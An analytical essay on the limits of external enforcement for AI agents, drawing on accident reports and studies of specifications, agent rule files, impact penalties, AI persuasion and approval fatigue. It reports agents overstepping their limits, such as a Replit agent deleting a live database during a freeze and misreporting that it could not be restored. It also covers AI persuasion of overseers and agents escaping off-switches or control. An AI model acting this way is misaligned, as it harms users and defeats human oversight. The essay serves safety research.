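The Warsaw commission nevertheless gave the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well above the permitted 10 knots, a cockpit display showed it, and the crew could still have broken off the landing. The commission found that the design of the braking system also affected what the crew did, as did a manual that failed to explain how much runway a faster landing needs. On flight 2904, people made mistakes, and a safety control that worked exactly as designed took away their means of recovering.

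The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. NASA's requirements for spacecraft that carry people likewise call for manual override of automation. An override is a sensible remedy when a rule is applied in a situation its designers never imagined. However, it conflicts with the claim that external enforcement makes AI misbehavior impossible, because an AI might persuade a person to use the override. Designers have to decide whether that risk worries them more than the harm a rule could do if no one can override it.

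### A sentence that did not reach the programmers

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, the day it was due to land. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, published its findings in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other explanations, but it had little doubt about the probable cause.

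The lander was to descend on rocket engines and shut them down within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs detected contact. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 meters, and the jolt often made a sensor signal a landing for a few hundredths of a second. Engineers had seen this in a 1997 test. The system requirements seemed to address it by stating that use of the sensor data "shall not begin" until the lander was 12 meters above the surface, a figure later changed to 40.

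That sentence was not included in the software specification. JPL's board compared the two documents and found that every other requirement about the sensors had been carried over. The programmers were told to read each sensor 100 times a second, to reject any sensor that already indicated a landing when the lander reached 40 meters, and to report a landing after two consecutive positive readings from a good sensor.

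Their program fits those instructions closely. When the legs unfolded, the jolt would cause a sensor to give two positive readings in a row, and the program stored the result. About a minute later, at 40 meters above the ground, the program checked whether the sensor was stuck. The jolt was over by then, so the sensor passed. The program now had two consecutive positive readings from a good sensor, and it shut down the engines even though the readings were a minute old. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second instead of the planned 2.4.

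A proof that the program met the software specification might well have succeeded without preventing the accident, because nothing in that document required the program to forget old readings. A proof that the software specification implied the system requirements would have failed, because the specification left out a sentence from the requirements, and somebody would have noticed. This is a real argument for formal methods, and containment verification requires the same kind of link between an abstract model and a concrete one. But even the original sentence was ambiguous, because a programmer might reasonably think that storing a reading at 1,500 meters and acting on it at 40 meters does not count as using the data too early. The requirement also did not mention false signals from the legs, which were the reason it mattered.

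Another precaution contributed to the loss. Sudden increases in the computer's workload had caused trouble on earlier missions, so the requirements called for reading the sensors from well before the descent to keep the workload constant. Without that rule, the software could have started reading them at 40 meters, after the false signals had stopped.

A test in June 1998 nearly revealed the problem. Technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing, so no signal got through. They corrected the wiring and checked that the sensors responded to a push on the footpads, but did not repeat the unfolding. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts even listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures, but the contractor's description of its software and tests satisfied them. The error was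 discovered when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway. Adding one line of code to reset the stored result fixed the error.

### What a proof compares

On 5 October 1960, an American radar station in Greenland reported a massive missile attack from the Soviet Union. The radar and computers were working, but the radar was picking up its own signals reflected off the risen moon. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York, and nobody fired.

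The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith used this incident in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to explain what a proof about a program can establish. Smith distinguishes the program, the real world in which it acts, and a model of that world. The model represents certain objects and properties, such as missiles with positions and speeds, and has to leave out almost everything else to be usable. A proof of correctness shows that the program meets a specification written in terms of the model. No proof shows that the model fits the world the program acts on, because the world isn't a mathematical object. Smith therefore thought "correct" was a misleading word for consistency between two descriptions.

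The argument fits both accidents. The A320's model defined an aircraft with one unloaded leg as not on the ground, and the lander's model defined two positive readings as a landing. Logicians could have checked every deduction from those definitions without finding an error.

Dalrymple and colleagues' advice to model the world cautiously partly addresses this problem. It works when the designer knows which quantity is uncertain, such as the grip of a road. But caution about the speed and number of missiles would not have put the moon into the radar's model, because somebody would first have had to think of including it.

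Smith's argument shows that a proof cannot provide evidence about whether its model fits. That evidence has to come from tests, measurements and experience of the system in use. For example, the payment program's model contains suppliers, amounts and a daily count, and a company can compare all three with its bank statements every evening. The argument does not show that any particular model is wrong, or that people have no evidence about whether a model fits.

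### How often specifications are at fault

Accident reports are a poor guide to how common such errors are, because people write them only when an error ends badly. The reports also vary in depth. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found several in which investigators blamed software for the loss of a spacecraft but never examined how that software was developed.

Better evidence comes from projects' records of every error. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) traced the causes of errors that engineers had found while testing the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The study classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors arose most often from differences between the written requirements and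 what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999, had both problems.

Testing caught these errors before the spacecraft flew, so the study is evidence for the value of testing as well as the weakness of specifications. It covers two projects at one laboratory, several decades ago, but Lutz found that mistaken requirements were the leading source of dangerous errors.

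Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, concluded that developers of complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, they examined seven spacecraft whose software requirements changed because of problems after launch, so a proof finished on launch day would have covered only the old requirements.

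Mathematics should be a much easier case, since a theorem is already precise before anybody translates it into a formal language. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of problems that researchers use to test how well AI proves theorems in Lean. Automatic checkers made 4,833 findings in 13 versions of the collections. Most are warnings that a statement may be wrong, but 398 findings have a machine-verifiable certificate, showing for example that a "theorem" has a counterexample.

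Some of the errors would be dangerous in a safety rule. Lean's natural numbers are the whole numbers from zero up, so Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0. If a programmer used them to write the office agent's payment limit as "500 minus the amount is at least zero", any payment would satisfy the rule, even one of 700 euros, because Lean would evaluate 500 − 700 as 0. The checkers flagged 796 subtractions that might go wrong in this way. In another collection, a problem assumed that a repeating pattern had no period shorter than a given one. The translation counted zero as a period, and every pattern trivially repeats with period zero, so nothing could satisfy the assumption and any conclusion followed. The empty list in Moon and Varshney's experiment made a condition vacuous in a similar way.

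The 13 versions overlap heavily, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading their counts as error rates. Of the 398 certified findings, 199 are of one kind in one collection, where files stated something as an axiom, so a solver could "prove" it by citing it. The largest collection gives a more useful figure of 141 certified findings among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. That is a minimum in one sense, because the checkers can certify only mechanical errors and cannot detect when a well-formed statement differs in meaning from the original problem.

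AI can help to find errors of meaning, but in this audit it was imprecise. On 92 problems with known defects, GPT-5.2, now an old model, found 91% of the errors it was looking for, but only 24% of its alarms were right, so a person would still have had to check each one. A better method is to have an AI try to prove the statement and to be suspicious if it succeeds too easily. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how the AI system Aristotle solved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős by finding a trivial proof of a formal version that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until then. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) uses this method deliberately, instructing an AI auditor to treat any unexpectedly simple proof or disproof as a useful sign that the theorem was mistranslated.

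An AI that can find a trivial proof can presumably also find an action that satisfies a safety rule but defeats its purpose. Such actions may also be harder to guard against, because auditors of mathematics can compare each formal statement with a published original, while a company that wants its office agent to "do no harm" has no original to compare its rules with.

### Instructions that nothing enforces

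Most people who give rules to an AI agent write them in ordinary language. Coding projects often include a file of instructions that the agent reads before it starts work. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected such files from 64 popular projects and divided them into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 were rules about what the agent must or must not do. AI agents labeled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

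Of the rules, 83% concerned something that an operating system could in principle observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. But only 26.4% of those named everything that a program would need to know in order to enforce them. That leaves about 300 of the 1,361 rules. The others depend on facts about the project or the current task:

| Rule in the instructions | What an enforcement program still has to find out |
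|---|---|
| Never push to main directly | Nothing more |
| Never modify upstream source code | Which files came from outside the project |
| Run the full test suite before committing | Which command runs the tests, and whether it has run since the last change |
| Do not update dependencies without approval | Whether the user has approved an update in this task |

Rules about the order of events or the movement of data were the hardest to make precise, and 95% of them depended on such facts. Many of the rules in these files concern coding style, and an agent that broke them could do little damage, so the figures do not measure what share of important safety rules has the same gap. Still, people who write "run the tests" or "ask first" usually think they have given a complete instruction.

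In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit broke a rule it had been given only in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, an investor, was using the agent to build an application and had declared a freeze, telling it to change nothing without permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he soon did.

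No outside control malfunctioned. The agent had valid access to the database, and its command was valid. The freeze existed only as text given to the model, and models do not always follow such text. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

Zheng and colleagues propose having an agent translate ordinary instructions into precise rules, because the agent has already read the project and knows, for example, which command runs the tests. Their system, ActPlane, enforces the rules in the core of the operating system, where it can also detect actions the agent takes indirectly through a script. A working agent can add restrictions for itself but cannot weaken any rule that was in force before it started.

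Rules loaded in advance bind even a hostile agent, within the limits of what the system observes. Rules that an agent writes for itself offer less protection, because a scheming agent could write none. Zheng and colleagues describe them as help for an agent that is cooperative but makes mistakes. But even a rule loaded in advance is only as good as the foresight of its author, whether a person or another AI. On 361 tasks for personal assistants, safety rules that an agent had written beforehand prevented 74% of the unsafe behavior that occurred without them, a large improvement that still left about a quarter of it.

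### Allowing only what is on a list

The usual reply is that designers don't need to foresee every danger, because they can list what is allowed and forbid everything else, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. Designers will forget things under either method, but forgetting to permit something leads to a refusal, which is safe and which somebody will soon notice and report, while a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

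This is excellent advice for the office agent's payments. A list of approved suppliers stops payments to every fraudster, including those nobody has heard of. It would also have protected Lemkin's data, because an agent with write access only to a development copy cannot wipe the live database, however badly it misunderstands a freeze. No one has to predict which commands would do the damage. Replit's remedy is an allow-list in this sense.

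But the A320's braking system already worked as an allow-list. The software blocked the spoilers and thrust reversers unless listed conditions held, and in Warsaw that refusal caused the harm. Saltzer and Schroeder could treat a refusal as safe because they were writing about access to computer files. Refusing is safe only where doing nothing is safe, which is true of most payments but not of an aircraft with 1,300 meters of runway left. Doing nothing can also be unsafe for an agent that runs a hospital's drug orders or a power grid.

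Mars Polar Lander shows a different weakness. Its software allowed an engine shutdown under a short list of conditions, and the false signal satisfied them. Whoever writes an allow-list doesn't need to imagine every harmful action, but must still describe each permitted action exactly enough to exclude every harmful case. The seemingly exact rule "Pay an approved supplier up to 500 euros" permits the payment with medical details in its reference line, because its writer was thinking about money. Once somebody noticed the gap, the company could close it by replacing the free text with an invoice number that the payment program looks up.

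The approach therefore works best for narrow tasks where the agent needs only a few kinds of action, a program can check every detail of each one, and a person can deal with a refusal later. Even then, harm that builds up over many permitted payments has to be handled separately.

Outside narrow tasks, the amount of blocked work rises quickly, as it did with the strict version of Kairos. Zheng and colleagues' figures suggest one reason: if three-quarters of enforceable-looking rules depend on the project or the task, a fixed list written in advance will either leave out much legitimate work or be broad enough to allow dangerous actions. A coding agent that may run only ten named commands is fairly safe but not very useful. Adding a general command line makes it useful again, but then, as Franco and Gershenson's result about interpreters implies, one can no longer tell much from the list about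 what the agent can do.

Lists also grow. A company that starts with 30 approved suppliers will need a 31st, and a developer whose agent can write only to a development copy will eventually want the changes in the live system. Each time the list blocks legitimate work, someone has a reason to add an entry, usually in a hurry and with one case in mind. In a cautious arrangement for Lemkin's application, the agent would prepare a change to the live database, and a separate program would make a backup and test the change on a copy before applying it. This would slow every update, and the designer would still have to decide what the test should look for.

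## Damage from actions that were each allowed

Suppose the office agent's rules contain no mistake about any single payment. Every supplier on the list is honest, no payment exceeds 500 euros, and the payment program counts correctly. The agent can still do serious damage, because checking each action doesn't limit what the actions add up to, when they happen, or how other people and machines react to them.

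### What the office agent can spend

If the agent uses its full allowance of 10,000 euros every day, it spends 300,000 euros in thirty days, and the payment program correctly approves all 600 payments. Whoever set the limits was probably thinking of one busy day. The likely loss is smaller than this maximum, because the suppliers deliver what the company pays for and the company may be able to return some of the goods.

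A cumulative limit caps the total over a longer period. Say the company has ordinary bills of 30,000 euros a month and allows at most 40,000 in any thirty days. The worst case for thirty days falls from 300,000 euros to 40,000. The payment program can enforce this easily, since it only has to keep a longer record. But if the limit is worded so that the count restarts on the first of each month, the agent can spend 40,000 euros in the last four days of one month and another 40,000 in the first four days of the next.

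Even a well-worded spending limit allows a lot of damage. An agent that pays the genuine bills and wastes the remaining 10,000 euros each month costs the company 120,000 euros a year without ever reaching the limit. If an agent wastes the whole allowance in four days, the program blocks the rent and insurance payments for the next 26 days. Lowering the limit reduces the waste but makes missed bills more likely.

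The limit also counts only money that passes through the payment program. If the agent can place orders by email, the company may owe suppliers far more than it has paid them. If the company runs three agents with separate counters, the worst case triples. A shared counter would prevent the tripling, and a rule about orders would help with the emails, but someone has to think of each safeguard.

### The selling program of 6 May 2010

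On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

A fund manager wanted to protect a large portfolio against falling prices by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The firm used a program instructed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no instruction about price or time. The program sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same firm had used both human traders and programs that considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more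 than five hours.

High volume usually means plenty of buyers, so selling a fixed percentage of it is normally a cautious policy. That afternoon, few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought some of them and then traded them back and forth. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. All that trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster as the market got worse. The trouble spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

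CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that its controls on individual orders, including credit controls, limits on order size and price bands, all "operated as designed". It objected to the attention on the fund manager, arguing that the manager's sales were genuine hedging and made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. CME Group had its reputation to protect, and the 9% figure is a weak defense because the program was set to stay near that share.

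Looking for traders who were behaving oddly would not have helped either. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the exchange's own records, found that high-frequency traders traded on 6 May in the same way as on the previous three days, when their behavior had been harmless. It concluded that they did not cause the crash, and it describes a large, short-lived imbalance between long-term sellers and long-term buyers.

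A trader in London later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of canceling them, and US authorities said this had contributed to the imbalance. How much each party contributed is still disputed, but the selling program contributed without breaking any rule.

One automatic control did help. It stopped trading for five seconds when E-Mini prices had fallen far enough, and prices then began to recover. The control responded to the state of the whole market, which no check of a single order could have done. Designers of such a control have to know in advance which quantity to watch, and in a futures market the price is an obvious choice.

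### When every part works

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson built a theory around accidents of this kind. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes one at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst and was only beginning to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water at a trickle, as instructed. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

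No component failed, and more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. Leveson therefore distinguishes reliability from safety. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve meets its specification by studying the valve alone, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Similarly, whether a verified payment program is safe depends on the system around it.

Human decisions can add up in the same way. Before the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India, the plant's owners had eliminated refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff. Leveson writes that no single decision made the plant dangerous, but together they meant that any slight error could cause a major accident. People who make such decisions often have good reasons within their own department and can't see what other departments are deciding.

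Leveson treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints, and explains accidents by asking which constraint was missing or badly enforced. Her theory is therefore compatible with an enforcement layer, provided that the layer's rules cover interactions between components. A model of the whole English plant might have exposed the danger if it had included the heat of the reaction and allowed a fault to occur at any moment. But under her theory, we can't conclude that a system is safe just because every component passed its check.

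### Penalties for changing the world

Since nobody can list every bad combination, some AI researchers looked for a general measure of impact. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) pointed out that an objective covering one aspect of the world may implicitly treat the rest as unimportant, so an AI pursuing it might cause major disruption for a tiny gain in its task. If a program could measure disruption in general, an enforcement layer could refuse any action that would cause too much of it.

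Researchers tested such measures in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward for the task − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

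d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is a measure of how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, falls as the number of steps grows, and is 0 if the agent can't reach x. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable, so the penalty is larger.

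Researchers tested the relative reachability penalty in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the shortest route to a goal pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can recover it. A slightly longer route leaves the box recoverable. An agent without a penalty took the short route, while agents with relative reachability took the longer one. A cruder penalty, which measured only how easily the agent could return to the baseline, failed because both routes made a return impossible.

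The choice of baseline, the state an agent compares the world with, caused stranger behavior. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents that used the starting state as the baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. Another test rewarded agents for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Some agents that used what would have happened if they had never acted as the baseline rescued the vase, then put it back on the belt to break, since it would have broken without them. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed both incentives.

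Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had introduced that baseline along with a different measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect in future after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. If ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is

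Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

divided by a scaling term and multiplied by a weight, λ. The auxiliary goals can be random. Wrecking a machine interferes with almost anything one might later want to do in a factory, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will tend to preserve the machine too. The penalty also counts gains in ability, and this discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch.

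| Behavior to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Turner and colleagues tested relative reachability with the older baseline. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalized gains. Their own successful agent had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test.

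### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical beyond gridworlds. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colors. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green patterns, which do not affect its reward.

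Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran AUP there with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration of the game. On four tasks, the agent's side effects were 27.8%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of those of the same type of agent without a penalty. It earned about as much reward or more on three tasks and less on the fourth. These are good results for a method that had no information about green cells, but the side effects were still far from zero, and the agents were tested in the environments where they had trained. With a strong enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

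Simulations like these are best at exposing bad ideas. One small simulated restaurant is enough to show that the starting state is a poor baseline, but a measure that passes five tests may still have a sixth problem. The SafeLife score exists only because the designers decided that green cells were what mattered and kept that from the agent, whereas a company has no complete list of what matters to it.

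### Side effects in office work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured whether language-model agents make unauthorized changes while doing office work. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each contains a trap. In one, the user asks for a reply to a customer about an outage, and the trap is a linked internal ticket where the agent might also comment. Each task has a researcher-written list of the changes the user authorized, and a program, rather than another AI, compared that list with the changes the agent made.

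In 15.2% of 2,211 runs across 11 models, the tools carried out a change that the user had not authorized. This also happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, which an ordinary test would have counted as successes. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes had effects visible outside the company. The rate was roughly twice as high when the records were linked to each other or spread across several tools.

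Ambiguous requests account for much of the total. When models were asked to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and there were two, they often picked one, although their instructions told them to ask. The test counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation, even if the model guessed correctly. On tasks without ambiguity, models still overstepped in 4.1% of the successful runs.

These figures measure whether actions were permitted, not whether they did harm, and an extra comment on an internal ticket may hurt nobody. The tasks were built around traps, so the rates can't be applied to ordinary work. Newer models have also replaced several of those tested. The comparison between models is more informative, because the results depended heavily on the model even though the outside controls were identical. All 11 models had the same tools and instructions, yet their rates ranged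 from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed almost the same share of tasks, but DeepSeek's rate was more than three times as high.

An enforcement layer could have blocked all of these changes if it had been given the researchers' list for each task. Outside a test, somebody would have to work out that list from each request. If a request is ambiguous, nobody can do that until the user clarifies it.

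### Why there is no general impact limit

A general measure of harmful impact would make such lists unnecessary. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why the measures proposed so far do not achieve this.

They all need a safe baseline, and doing nothing is not always safe, as the Warsaw accident showed. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that if every action of a car-driving agent is compared with a crash, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Baselines also struggle with whether an agent should undo its own effects. It should close the front door after going out but should not put the vase back on the belt, and Lindner and colleagues found that existing baselines either allow both or discourage both.

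Small actions can also have large effects that don't matter. In a chaotic system such as the weather, almost any movement eventually changes the details everywhere. A measure that counts all these changes will stop the agent from acting, and relaxing it enough to permit ordinary work may also allow real damage. The measure therefore has to include some criterion for which changes are bad.

That notion has to come from people. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, shows that relative reachability and AUP are both cases of one formula, a weighted sum of changes in value. People choose the values and weights, much as they write a policy. Random goals worked surprisingly well in small test environments, but we have no good reason to expect them to account for an employee's privacy or a supplier's solvency.

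More recent work therefore has the designer supply the judgments. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP to language-model agents by using scores from weaker models and other checkers. Their method kept violations close to a chosen rate, but it can adjust only if something detects a violation after it happens.

An enforcement layer would also struggle to calculate impact at the moment of a request. The payment program receives a supplier and an amount. To calculate an AUP penalty, it would need to predict how the payment changes what the agent could achieve later, which requires a model of the company and its suppliers. In a market, the enforcement layer would also have to predict what every other trader's program was about to do. And a scheming agent could search for harmful actions that the measure scores as low-impact. None of the gridworld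 or SafeLife experiments tested this.

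## Experiments and field studies on the people who run the controls

Nobody can list every harmful combination of actions in advance, so companies give certain people the power to approve exceptions, change rules and respond to alarms. The claim that external enforcement makes AI misbehavior impossible therefore assumes that nothing will lead these people to misuse that power. Researchers have measured how people respond to arguments from an AI and to repeated approval requests from a computer.

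### The AI-box role-plays of 2002

Around 2002, some people proposed keeping a future AI on sealed hardware, with only a text channel to its programmers, until it convinced them that it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, answered that an AI much more intelligent than people would persuade them to release it. Others replied that they could always refuse.

Yudkowsky tested this by playing the AI in two private text conversations, each at least two hours long. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Russell would have received $10 and McFadzean $20 for keeping the AI locked up, but both let it out. In a mailing-list post that July, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to prove wrong the people who could not imagine being convinced.

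Two such results count against the claim that nobody could ever be talked into it, but they show little else. The players agreed never to reveal what they had said, because Yudkowsky thought readers who saw the winning argument would insist it would not have worked on them. Without transcripts, nobody can repeat the test with the same argument, or tell whether it would have persuaded a guard responsible for a real machine or only a player with a few dollars at stake. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

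The rules that Yudkowsky published afterwards also favor the AI. The gatekeeper decides alone, has to keep talking, and cannot delay by asking for a week to think. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a later game that the AI player lost. One commenter there said that with a real AI they would think about its arguments overnight and ask other people, which the rules forbid.

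### Persuasion by real AI systems

Researchers can now run such tests with actual AI systems and thousands of people, and they publish their methods. In Salvi and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they agreed with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. If human debaters persuaded half of their opponents, GPT-4 would persuade nearly 65%. Without the personal information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

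*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that supplying information was the most effective persuasive strategy. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views shifted.

The largest comparison of AI and skilled human persuaders so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

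| Who did the persuading | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the experiments with online workers and debaters, none of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI average.

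The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The claims did not have to be true, because participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

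The fourth experiment measured how much participants donated. They received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

### From an opinion to a changed control

These experiments are very different from getting a trained manager to add a fraudster to the supplier list. The participants had volunteered for online surveys. They had no duty to refuse and no colleague to consult, and they lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Even the donation came out of a pound the researchers had just given them. They also did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, while a manager knows that the office agent is an AI. That knowledge may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling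 messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Other differences make the manager's position worse. In the experiments, the AI's average shift fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later, but a manager has to stay convinced only until the new supplier is on the list. The agent can also try again next week or write to another manager. Some people in the experiments also changed sides, which the averages don't show. Of those who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

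The experiments show that AI can be very persuasive in text, but nobody can calculate from them how likely a manager is to give in. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) write in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that researchers have acknowledged the threat but not yet studied it systematically, and that opinions differ on how effective such persuasion would be. They also report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried during an evaluation to convince people working on an open-source project to accept malicious code.

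The results suggest that an easy precaution is to limit the length and number of messages an agent can send to the people who approve its requests. But the AI that wrote at human length and speed still moved opinions by almost ten points.

### Approving out of habit

An agent can get a request approved without persuading anyone if the person who approves its requests has stopped reading them. Web browsers have long had a similar problem with security warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome to measure how people responded to more than 25 million of these warnings. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about the security of the connection, the rates were a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

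Akhawe and Felt took this as good news, because many experts had assumed that nearly everyone ignores warnings. They recommended showing fewer of them. Google later raised the share of people who heeded Chrome's connection warning from 37% to 62% by changing how the warning looked. Some warnings are false alarms, so clicking through isn't always a mistake, but even in the best case people overrode one warning in ten.

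Coding agents ask for approval far more often than browsers do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are clearly willing to refuse the agent, although many of them may just want a different design.

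In one experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually have run if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

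The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, and people may take more care with their own company's database. But the environment was just as artificial at the start of a session as at the end, so its artificiality does not easily explain why refusals became rarer. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

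People also loosen the controls in advance. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of those rules allow an interpreter such as Python. Franco and Gershenson's argument about whitelists implies that such a rule permits almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that learned from past approvals could therefore start automatically allowing actions that someone had approved only because they were tired.

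### Rules that people wrote for themselves

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people do better if they set the rules calmly beforehand. The 113 participants came from outside the software industry, and each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

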